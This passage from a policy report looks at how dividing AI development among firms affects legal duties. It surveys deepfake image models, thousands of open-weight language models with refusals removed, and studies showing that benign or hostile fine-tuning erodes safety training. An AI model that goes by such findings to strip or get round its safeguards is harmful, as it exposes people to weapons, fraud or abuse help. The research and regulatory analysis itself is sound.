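The disclosure rate for popular models is therefore far above 7.1 percent, but these models have become much less open. Part of the decline reflects a change in what people download. Small models that turn text into numbers for searching and sorting fell from about three-quarters of downloads in the early years to a third in 2025. Their developers often used public datasets and named them. Newer text and image generators are worth more money, so their developers have more reason not to disclose their data.

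Repackaging may also contribute. Three groups that mostly convert other developers' models into formats that run more efficiently accounted for over 22 percent of downloads of models created in the latest year. Because these groups did not train the models they convert, they can only repeat what the original developers published. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use, because automated software can fetch the same model repeatedly. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

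Missing documentation breaches the AI Act only if someone was required to provide it, and for most downloads no one was. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters. By the standard estimate, a model that size would need about 41 trillion tokens of training data to reach the EU's threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, and hardly anyone would train so small a model on so much text. The AI Act would not normally require a training-data summary for a model below the threshold, regardless of how many companies made it.

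A minority of downloads in 2025 were of very large models, which raised the average size of a downloaded model to 20.8 billion parameters. Models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Qwen, made up 14 percent of downloads of models created in the latest year. If either developer left out a summary it owed, that would affect more people than blank pages for a hundred thousand hobby projects.

These figures do not measure compliance with the EU's duty to publish a training-data summary. The data end in August 2025, the month the duty began, and the grace period for older models is still running. A developer can also publish the summary on its own website and leave the Hugging Face field empty, or fill in the field without writing a proper summary. To measure compliance, researchers would need to start with general-purpose models released since August 2025, identify each provider, and look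 for its summary. The sample would include very few fine-tuned models, because few modifiers pass the one-third threshold.

More of these gaps could breach California's training-data law, because it also covers small developers and many fine-tuned systems. The download and metadata figures end before the law's first deadline, in January 2026, so they cannot show how many developers have complied.

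### Deepfake models

Derivatives with few users can still do harm. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied models that people had adapted to generate pictures of particular individuals. It found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. People downloaded them about 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024.

The team also labelled 15,349 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. Of these, 2,083 were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96 percent of those people were women. The team found no sign that anyone depicted had consented. Some were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

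For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images, so they inferred sexual purposes from tags and descriptions. This method is uncertain, especially when a site's rules give uploaders a reason to be discreet. About 14 percent of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy". A download doesn't show how many images someone made, or whether they shared any.

Downloads were much less concentrated here than on Hugging Face as a whole. The 100 most popular celebrity models accounted for only about 10 percent of the total, and the average model had about 430 downloads. An auditor checking licences could reasonably give such a model little weight, but for the woman it depicts, 430 is a large number of strangers able to make fake pictures of her.

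Several parties could have acted, most obviously the uploaders. A few were very active, including one account that had posted 975 models, though about half of the 2,804 accounts had posted only one. The hosts could have enforced or clarified their rules. Hugging Face prohibited content about people who had not consented, but the labelled sample still included 197 deepfake models there, compared with 1,884 on Civitai. Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people on its site but did not clearly ban models that could make them.

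Civitai had shown that it could screen uploads when it chose to. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models intended for child abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce photorealistic images of children. EU law requires online platforms to handle notices about illegal content, but that helps only after someone has found and reported a model.

The developers of the original models had fewer options once they had released the parameters. A company that keeps an image generator on its own servers can block requests for named people, but it loses that control if it releases the model for download, even if it did all the earlier work alone. The loss therefore comes from open release, not from the number of companies involved. The EU's new ban on AI systems that make such sexual images may not help much either, because it is unclear whether a hobbyist's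 model file counts as a system, and a site that only hosts the file is probably neither a provider nor a deployer.

### Models with safeguards removed

Developers of open-weight language models usually train them to refuse dangerous requests, but other people publish versions without those refusals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had flagged 16.5 percent of them under its content policy. The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The tenth most downloaded model had about 2.6 million, so the top ten accounted for at least a seventh of the total, and a typical model probably had far fewer downloads than the average.

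*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a later count by the AI security company 10a Labs, covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 12,360 repositories connected with the removal of safeguards, roughly 0.6 percent of those on Hugging Face. They included 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 repackaged copies. The two counts use different search methods and definitions, so the small difference between their totals can't be used to measure growth. 10a Labs searched for candidates by keyword and classified them with GPT-5. It counted repositories, not downloads or distinct models.

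10a Labs found that the people who modify models are mostly not the people who copy them. Only 24 percent of the accounts that produced modified models also redistributed them, and it found no sign that the two groups coordinated. Three accounts made 52 percent of the repackaged copies, so acting against them would have been simpler than pursuing more than a thousand producers. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but copies remain elsewhere, so removing the original or a single account does not withdraw the model.

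The count also included 1,643 software projects on GitHub that used or recommended such models. A quarter of them were classed as explicitly malicious, such as those built for fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Some people want a model without refusals for security research or fiction, so the number of models is a poor measure of how many people are doing harm.

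In one commercial example, Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an independent developer to modify a model from the French company Mistral so that it would refuse fewer requests. Venice sells the modified version, and people with no evident connection to any of the three have since published 73 repackaged copies. Unless the change was large enough to make someone else the provider, the EU's documentation duties stay with Mistral, whose documents describe the original model, which refuses more.

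About 41 percent of the repositories in the 10a Labs count involve models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 operations, far too few to trigger the EU's safety duties for models with systemic risk. The original developer would not have had those duties even if it had released a version without safeguards itself, so dividing the work doesn't avoid a legal duty to keep the safeguards. It does make it harder to find out who removed them.

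## Experiments on whether safeguards survive a change of hands

People who fine-tune a model may weaken its safeguards, even though most of them don't want to make it dangerous. Researchers have been measuring this effect since 2023, and their results help show who could carry out a duty to keep a model safe.

### Harmless training and lost refusals

In an early test, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The models were Meta's downloadable Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which outsiders could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. They gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies. After one pass through the Alpaca data, the share of replies graded most harmful rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo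 and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama. Mixing safety examples into the training data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's share only to about 20 percent.

Those models are now obsolete, but Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found the same effect in two newer ones, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on Alpaca and a similar dataset, repeated each training run five times with different random seeds, and tested the results on 440 unsafe requests. In every case, the models complied with substantially more requests than before. The size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. After four passes through the same data, one version of the smaller model complied with 73 percent of the requests and another with 82 percent.

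Fraser and colleagues also trained the smaller model on its own answers to the same questions. This did far less damage, which suggests that unfamiliar content matters more than the training process itself. Finch's interview transcripts are probably unlike anything Norrland's model would have written, so training on them would put the model's refusals at some risk.

The same Canadian research institute complicated this picture a year later. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and asked each version 1,840 unsafe questions. Another model, Llama Guard, judged the answers. These are the shares it flagged as harmful, for the versions that had become best at their new task:

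| Model | Before fine-tuning | After school maths | After science questions with reasoning | After multiple-choice science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% |
| Qwen, 8 billion | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% |

Most of the changes are small, though the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model became much safer after maths training. The two alarming figures in the last column are largely errors by the judge, Llama Guard. After training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models often answered everything with a single letter, and Llama Guard classed many of those letters as harmful. Results also depended on the test questions used. After maths training, the larger Llama model looked safer than the original on one set of unsafe questions and less safe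 on another.

The two Canadian studies conflict less than they appear to, because Fraser and colleagues counted how often a model did what it was asked, while Llama Guard checks for harmful content. A model can comply with a harmful request without producing harmful content. Still, the later study shows that fine-tuning doesn't always make models less safe.

### Medical models and repairs

Medicine is a useful test because developers do adapt models for it. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a plausible clinical assistant, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters fine-tuned on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The paper reports that the model's refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 87.0 to 57.5 percent after fine-tuning, while its score on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5 to 50.6 percent. A developer who checked only the medical score would have missed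 the drop in refusals.

Other medical results vary widely. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a measure of unsafe responses rose from 1.6 to 61.2 for UltraMedical, a medical version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only to 4.8 for another medical version of the same model. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) instead found UltraMedical consistently safer than the model it was built from, and three other medical families less safe. The two papers may have tested different versions of UltraMedical. A hospital choosing a model could reach opposite conclusions about UltraMedical's safety depending on which paper it read.

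Comparisons based on Qwen3 are more consistent. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese conversations, gave the original 8-billion-parameter model a safety score of 5.60 and its medical version 4.50, with a larger drop at 32 billion parameters. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) examined clinical errors instead of refusals, and a medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety measure. The highest figure for training on harmless data comes from *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), in which audio models' compliance with unsafe requests rose from single digits to as much as 87 percent. The researchers selected the training data to produce this effect, so an ordinary developer would be unlikely to see one so large.

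Modifiers can often repair the damage. *NeST* (2026) covers ten models that developers had adapted for particular fields, languages or kinds of reasoning. Attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 44.5 percent of the time on average before the adaptation, 53.8 percent after it, and 0.8 percent after a repair. *SafeGene* (2026) tested a reusable safety add-on across five model families. The corresponding averages were 32.2, 39.9 and 28.4 percent, with no loss of skill at the new task. Both papers were promoting a repair method, so their figures may overstate the benefits. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that a different repair usually made the Llama models safer but worse at their task. On the science questions, it made the larger Qwen model less safe and worse at the task.

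Finch could therefore try to repair its model's refusals if they have weakened. It has both the original parameters and its own version, so it can run the same questions on each and compare the answers. Separation isn't the cause of the loss, because Norrland would have weakened the refusals in much the same way if it had done the fine-tuning itself. But Norrland would have had its own safety data and test results, whereas Finch may not know which tests the original had passed.

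People can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards on purpose, as the thousands of such models on Hugging Face show.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea that a model can't easily reveal what it never learned. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents about dangerous areas of biology. The filter first looked for suspicious terms. The strictest version dropped every document with at least two of them, roughly 8 to 9 percent of the total. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which decided which to keep. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

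The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered one on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and about as well on everything else. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material. The models substantially resisted this through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless data didn't give the models the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a finished model's handling of chosen topics.

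Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information along with the question, as a search tool might. Circuit breaking helped in that case, but no defence they tried survived both further training and supplied information. Filtering also doesn't seem to work against general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because specialist knowledge comes from a few documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness almost anywhere. So a filtered model could lose its refusals as easily as any other model.

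The models were also small, had no chat training, and faced mostly multiple-choice questions. Evidence from a much larger model is less encouraging. Before training its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. It found that the larger gpt-oss model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that whether filtering works may depend on the details of the filter. Halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing it, so the gpt-oss result is only weak evidence against the stricter approach.

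If filtering works at scale, only the dataset builder or the original developer can do it, because Finch can't remove documents from a training run that has already finished. Textgrove could filter its dataset once and benefit every developer who used it, but the AI Act doesn't require it to, and Norrland could add the same documents back from another source.

### Testing the worst a modifier could do

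Before releasing a model, a developer can also estimate how dangerous it might become in someone else's hands, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled modifier who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They took on that role and used OpenAI's own training methods to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as they could in biology and cyberattacks.

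OpenAI compared the modified model with o3, a closed model it had rated below "High", the company's level for capabilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. The modified model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On outside tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's open model. The extra cyber training helped little, and the model solved none of the simulated company networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group concluded that even this version did not reach "High", and OpenAI released the models.

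Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why their test might understate the danger. Their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they did not try restoring the filtered documents. The released parameters will also stay available, and people who modify them later will have better methods. The paper warns that if each of many developers shows only that its model is slightly more dangerous than those already available, a series of acceptable releases could lead to a level of danger that nobody would have accepted in one step.

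Thinking Machines, an American developer, ran a comparable test in 2026 before releasing its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that versions fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than other developers' existing open models. The paper gives no scores, and it describes only training the models to comply, not the extra training in dangerous skills that OpenAI attempted. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling.

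*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) calls worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step before an open release. A small developer might struggle to meet that standard. Norrland could afford to remove its own model's refusals and test the result, but probably not to hire biologists and imitate a modifier with millions of dollars to spend.

### How much an original developer can foresee

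The Commission's guidelines assume that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effect of a large change by another firm. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, agree that original developers are unlikely to predict or address every later change. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that a developer may be unable to see or influence what people do with a model once they have downloaded it.

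The experiments only partly support the Commission's assumption, because the amount of computing a modifier uses is a poor guide to what the original developer can foresee. OpenAI imagined a modifier with $3 million to spend on computing. At the chip price and speed in the Pell Labs example, that buys about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than a third of what it took to train Stratum's 70-billion-parameter model. A rich developer can therefore test for some changes that the guidelines would count as large, at least in the fields it thinks to examine.

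Small changes can be harder to foresee in detail. The hostile training in *Deep Ignorance* used about one token for every 1,800 in the original run, and the clinical assistant lost a third of its refusals after training on only 8,000 conversations. Norrland can predict that some versions of its model will refuse less, but not that Finch's will, and it can't test a version it has never heard of. Finch can test its own version, but normally has no duty to if its changes fall below the one-third threshold. Williams and colleagues note that a modifier may weaken safeguards without knowing it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that safety documentation apply only to the exact version its author tested, and that anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model evaluate it again.

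If Norrland hosted the fine-tuning, it could test Finch's version, monitor its use and cut off access. Thinking Machines, which sells hosted fine-tuning, recommends it as a stage before open release. The GPT-3.5 Turbo result shows that hosting alone doesn't preserve refusals, but the host can still act when they weaken.

### Who can install, undo and check each safeguard

Most of these experiments test a model on its own with prepared questions. Tallis's chatbot would also have standing instructions and perhaps filters, which could catch a bad answer or make one more likely. The experiments also do not measure harm to real people. Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases in 2025 of a modification causing concrete harm, partly because causation is hard to prove.

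The experiments also mostly compare an original model with a single modified version. In a chain like Stratum, Alba, Brix and Corvo, the losses might add up, or Corvo might repair what Alba had damaged, and we can't tell which from results for two parties. Casper and colleagues argue that longer chains give any one participant more opportunity to introduce harmful behaviour and make it harder to tell who did.

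For an open-weight model, the evidence points to roughly this division:

| Safeguard and stage | Who can install it | Who can undo it | Who can detect its loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, before the first training run | Dataset builder or original developer | A modifier with enough of the missing material; a user can get round it by supplying information | Anyone able to test the model's knowledge |
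| Refusals, after the main training | Original developer; a modifier can restore them | Any modifier, even by accident | Modifier or system provider, by comparing the model with its original |
| Circuit breaking, after the main training | Original developer or modifier | Any modifier, even by accident | Anyone able to test the model's knowledge |
| Filters on requests and answers, in the finished product | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model; outsiders only by trying the product |
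| Monitoring and the power to withdraw access, while hosting | Whoever hosts the model, for its own service only | The original developer, permanently, by releasing the parameters | Anyone who sees that the parameters are public |

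## Do companies separate activities to avoid duties?

A model can lose its safeguards when it changes hands even if nobody intends it, and legal duties can lapse in the same way. Showing that a company divided the work *in order to* escape a duty therefore requires evidence about the company's decision.

### What would count as evidence

Timing is the easiest sign of avoidance for an outsider to check. A developer would look suspicious if it moved its training into a separate company a few weeks before a law took effect but changed nothing in countries without such a law. This would not prove that it was avoiding the law, because AI companies often sign partnerships and reorganise, and some of those changes will fall near a legal deadline by chance.

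After a split, a company that still chooses the data, pays for the work and gets the model before anyone else has given up less control than its contracts suggest. Stability AI's support for LAION and CompVis fits part of that description, but both groups published their work for everyone.

Internal statements are the best evidence and the hardest to get. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales used documents disclosed in trials to study pollution that cost the chemical company DuPont around a billion dollars. The documents let them rule out ignorance, bad luck and poor governance as explanations. They concluded that polluting had been a rational choice for DuPont, given a reasonable estimate of its chances of getting caught, even if prevention would have cost less than the damage to people's health. The nearest equivalent for split AI development is probably the chat message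 from the Getty trial about giving the academic model a separate name, but an engineer at another company wrote it.

Finally, an arrangement needs some explanation if it costs more, takes longer and has no benefit except lighter duties. One example would be a developer that has the chips and staff to finish a training run but pays three unrelated companies to do a third of it each.

These tests are harder to use than they look because the law already applies some of them. The EU treats training that others carry out on a developer's behalf as the developer's own, and California adds up the revenue of companies under common control. A developer that kept control of its partners would therefore often keep the duties too. To lose the duties, it would have to give up control, and the arrangement would look much like an ordinary licence or sale.

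### Ordinary reasons for dividing the work

Cost explains much of why companies separate these activities. Pell Labs, the hypothetical start-up, needed about $194 million of computing for its training run, while a firm that downloads an open-weight model gets the result of such a run for free. Skill is another reason, since a company that makes software for programmers knows how programmers work and has the tools to train a model on realistic tasks, but may have no experience of training a general model from scratch.

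A smaller firm that builds on a released model can compete with OpenAI or Anthropic without matching their spending. The developer that released the model gains users and weakens rivals that charge for theirs. Researchers normally publish their work so that others can check and extend it.

Companies can have these motives and also want to avoid the law. For example, a manager may like an arrangement because it is cheap and then notice that it brings less paperwork.

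### Cursor's coding model and Kimi K2.5

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI agents, made by a San Francisco company of the same name. In March 2026 the company launched a model, Composer 2, to more than a million daily users. According to the investor Tunguz, a developer discovered within hours that Cursor had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

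In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on 20 March, Moonshot said it was proud to provide the foundation for Composer 2 and that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor then confirmed the connection, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), after users had found references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training.

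Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. The report cites a web page that Cursor accessed on 24 March, so it must have appeared after the confirmation. The report says Cursor chose Kimi after testing candidates on coding knowledge, how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and whether they could keep track of a program's state, and after considering how efficiently they would run. Cursor then trained Kimi further on a large collection of mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning on simulated programming sessions. On Cursor's own benchmark, Kimi scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3.

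Cursor clearly exceeded the threshold in the EU's one-third rule. A modifier that uses a third of the original compute contributes a quarter of the final total, because 1/3 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 1/4, and Cursor contributed about three-quarters. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) put Cursor's share at 85 percent for the successor, Composer 2.5, released on 18 May. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* confirms that this model also started from Kimi K2.5.

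| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi's share of the total compute | About 25% | About 15% |
| Cursor's compute as a multiple of Kimi's | 3 | 5.7 |
| EU indicator for becoming a provider | More than 0.33 | More than 0.33 |
| Kimi compute at which the total would pass 10^25 operations | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| The same figure in training tokens | 13 trillion | 7.8 trillion |

The last row uses the standard estimate of training compute, which is 6 × parameters × tokens. Kimi has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, so the calculation for Composer 2 is 2.5 × 10^24 ÷ (6 × 3.2 × 10^10), or about 13 trillion tokens. That would not be unusual for a model of this size. If Moonshot trained Kimi on more than that, the EU would presume that Composer 2 poses systemic risk, and Cursor would have the safety duties as well as the duty to document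 its changes. Robinson's "about a quarter" is too rough to decide the question if the total is close to the threshold.

All this assumes that Cursor supplies the model in the EU and that the model counts as general-purpose. Cursor could argue that the model doesn't count because it was specialised in coding, but that argument looks weak, since Cursor started from a general model and people also use Composer to answer questions and write plans. Fireworks' part in the training doesn't change much, because Fireworks ran the model to generate practice attempts, while Cursor calculated the parameter changes and sent them over after each step.

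Cursor's use of Kimi is a poor example of avoiding duties. Tunguz gives commercial reasons for the choice: Composer 2 came close to the best models at an eighth of the price, and the leading American open models were eight months old on average, compared with seven weeks for the Chinese ones. There is no sign that Cursor controls Moonshot, or that a legal deadline explains the launch date. Most importantly, training Kimi further gave Cursor more potential duties. If Cursor had put an unmodified Kimi into its editor, Moonshot would ordinarily have remained the model's only provider in the EU.

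Cursor's apparent failure to name the base model at launch is harder to excuse. Cursor may have wanted customers to think of Composer as its own work, or worried about how they would react to a Chinese model, but both explanations are guesses. Until somebody identified the base model as Kimi, customers could not look up its documentation or known weaknesses. A single company that built the whole model would have had no supplier to name, so splitting development did cause this gap. EU law might not have closed it, because the technical documentation from a company that modifies a model goes to authorities and to firms that build on the model, not to programmers who use it.

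### Licences that exclude the EU

Some developers release a model but refuse to license it in Europe. This unusual division of work leaves someone else to bring the model to the EU.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. The policy attached to its licence doesn't grant the right to use its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. This restriction doesn't apply to people who only use a product containing the models. Meta says in its FAQ that a company based elsewhere may also sell such a product in the EU as it normally would.

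That would be a strange way to escape the AI Act. Meta would also have to rule out products for the EU market to pass on the role of provider, but it expressly allows them. It would probably still be the provider of any Llama model that reached the EU in such a product.

The timing is more suggestive. The September 2024 terms for Llama 3.2 contain the same clause, as Durner noted at the time in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*. Hugging Face's pages for those models also blocked downloads from the EU. The AI Act had entered into force the month before, although its duties for general-purpose models would not apply for almost another year. For Llama 4, the news site The Decoder reports that Meta blamed "regulatory uncertainties" surrounding the Act.

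This is a public, though second-hand, statement that a law affected who could use a model. But uncertainty about a rule is different from wanting to avoid a known duty. The clause in Llama 3.2 also covered only the multimodal models, while the Act's duties apply to text models too. If those duties had been Meta's main concern, it would probably have withheld both kinds. Something specific to pictures, such as data protection law on photographs of people, may have mattered at least as much.

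Tencent, a Chinese technology company, excludes more than Meta does. Tencent (2025) opens the licence for its image generator Hunyuan Image 3.0 by stating that it "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea". For a related model that makes 3D objects, Tencent defines the licensed territory as everywhere except those places. Because the limit depends on where someone uses the model, not where a company has its headquarters, it comes closer than Meta's to a clear exclusion of the EU market.

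Tencent gave no reason for the exclusion, so the list of countries is the main clue to its motive, and the list doesn't clearly point to AI law. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Tencent released its video generator, HunyuanVideo, with the same exclusion on 3 December 2024, before South Korea's parliament had passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Copyright or privacy law could explain the list at least as well.

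The exclusion affects users. Arunderan, a forum member in the EU with no supplier to consult, asked in *Hunyuan License?* whether he was allowed to publish videos made with the model. He had heard a rumour that someone else had taken one down over the licence.

Staying out of a market is a lawful way to avoid its rules, and companies in other industries do it openly. It becomes a problem when the model reaches that market anyway without its records, as in the example of Norrland's Canadian licence.

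### Meta's research release of LLaMA

Meta's first LLaMA models are an older example of a restriction that failed. In February 2023, Meta released them to approved researchers under a licence that prohibited commercial use. Within about a week, somebody had leaked the parameters, and anyone could download them.

Other people soon built on the LLaMA models. In March, a team at Stanford University made Alpaca by fine-tuning the smallest model on 52,000 instructions and answers, which the team had generated with an OpenAI model. The data and fine-tuning cost less than $600. (The Alpaca data in the fine-tuning experiments came from this project.) A few weeks later, researchers from several universities released Vicuna, a LLaMA model trained on conversations people had shared from ChatGPT.

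Meta's licensing decisions give some reason to doubt that it was using a research label to get public development work done. Its licence barred other companies from using the models commercially, and in July 2023 it released Llama 2 on terms that allowed most of them to do so. The EU was still negotiating its rules for general-purpose models. If Meta had wanted a research label as protection from those rules, it would have had more reason to keep the label than to drop it. The episode does show that a developer may be unable to keep a model within research once other people have the parameters.

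### Liability and small firms in dangerous trades

Economists have looked for deliberate separation in industries where the harm is easier to count. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards such as workplace exposures that cause disease many years later. The damages can be enormous, but by the time victims sue, the company has had years to close, sell its assets or pay out its profits.

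A large manufacturer with substantial assets to lose might gain by leaving the most dangerous step to a small firm that will have little money, or no longer exist, when claims arrive. To test this, Ringleb and Wiggins analysed how many small firms entered different parts of the US economy between 1967 and 1980, a period in which liability rules changed. They linked the rule changes to substantial shifts in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors, and suggested that spinning off hazardous work might be a significant problem.

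New firms are only indirect evidence that companies separate activities to avoid duties, because they may have started on their own, without taking over a task from anyone. *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (Hamilton, 1998) shows that stricter liability can attract small firms even when every firm can pay its claims in full, so that none enters to avoid liability. In Hamilton's example, an accident causes damage of b + βy², where y is a firm's output, b is the fixed part of the damage and β determines how quickly the damage grows with output. The most efficient output is then √(b/β). If a change in the law quadruples β, each firm should halve its output, which leaves room for new firms unless higher prices reduce demand too much.

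A later paper, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, also did not clearly find that the number of small firms had grown. It compared American states that adopted strict liability for pollution at different times. Strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of accidental releases overall, but small firms, partly sheltered from claims, may have specialised in riskier processes.

### Parent companies and the Bestfoods ruling

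*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) uses a better natural experiment. Under the US Superfund law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, which costs an average of $43 million per site. The question is whether a parent company must pay if its subsidiary goes bankrupt.

Until 1998, whether a parent company had to pay for a subsidiary's pollution depended on where the plant was. Courts in some regions held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. Courts in other regions held it liable only if it had abused the corporate structure, for instance through fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. A parent could still be liable for such abuse or for running the polluting facility itself, but not for ordinary supervision of the subsidiary. The ruling therefore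 gave parents more protection in the first group of regions and changed little in the others.

Akey and Appel compared the two groups from 1994 to 2003, using data on the plants of 6,953 parent companies. They mainly compared plants that belonged to the same parent or used the same chemicals but were in different regions.

| Outcome after the ruling | Change relative to the other regions |
|---|---|
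| Toxic ground pollution by subsidiaries | Up 5 to 9% |
| The same, with publicly traded parents | Up about 17% |
| The same, at plants with no parent company | None detected |
| Changes to production that reduce pollution | Down 15 to 17% |
| Output and employment | None detected |
| Chance that a subsidiary is a high credit risk | Up 23%, or about one percentage point |

Plants without a parent company are a useful comparison, because a ruling about parent companies should not affect them. Output didn't rise either, so companies most likely spent less on preventing pollution. The effect was strongest among financially weak subsidiaries, which are the most likely to leave bills unpaid.

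Later work has cast doubt on the headline figure. Most plants reported no ground pollution, and because the logarithm of zero is undefined, the study added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms. On that scale, a rise from zero to one pound counts as much as a rise from 1,000 to 2,001. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, reran one of the simpler calculations on the original data. They got the same positive effect, 0.047, with the original method, but −0.050, with a standard error of 0.138, with a Poisson model, which can handle zeros.

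The 95 percent range around the new estimate runs from a fall of about 27 percent to a rise of about 25 percent, so it is not evidence that pollution fell, and the original result lies well within it. Cohn and colleagues also did not rerun the more detailed comparisons within the same parent company. But the total amount of extra pollution is much less certain than "5 to 9 percent" suggests. The drop in prevention is less vulnerable to this objection, because the original study measured it by whether a plant had taken preventive measures, not by how many pounds it released.

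In *Discussion*, the finance economist Sussman (2019) called the study careful but raised two points about how to interpret it. First, an independent company can also go bankrupt and leave a toxic site behind, so the problem isn't limited to subsidiaries. Second, regulators may have responded to the ruling after the study period, so the effect may not have lasted.

The study measures how companies behaved after the court ruling strengthened the protection they got from subsidiaries they already had. It does not show whether they created those subsidiaries to get that protection.

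### Selling the polluting plant

Research on plant sales bears more directly on the decision to separate. In *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) studied 888 sales of polluting American plants between 2000 and 2020. They found no change in the sold plants' pollution relative to plants that stayed with their owners. They used Poisson models, so the objection about adding one pound doesn't apply.

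The results from Duchin and colleagues match two of the tests of intent. On timing, a company that had recently faced criticism or fines over the environment was nearly twice as likely as average to sell a polluting plant. Sales of non-polluting plants did not follow such criticism. On control, the buyers tended to be firms that already had supply or joint-venture ties with the seller, which probably let the seller keep access to what the plant produced.

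After a sale, the seller's environmental ratings improved, and its chance of facing an EPA enforcement action fell by 4 to 8 percentage points. Some of that fall must be automatic, because the EPA can't penalise a company over a plant it no longer owns. On average, the buyers were less likely to default than the sellers, so sellers were not passing plants to firms that would collapse when a bill came. The buyers were more often private companies, and sellers seem to have been moving plants to owners that face less public scrutiny.

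### How far these results carry over to AI

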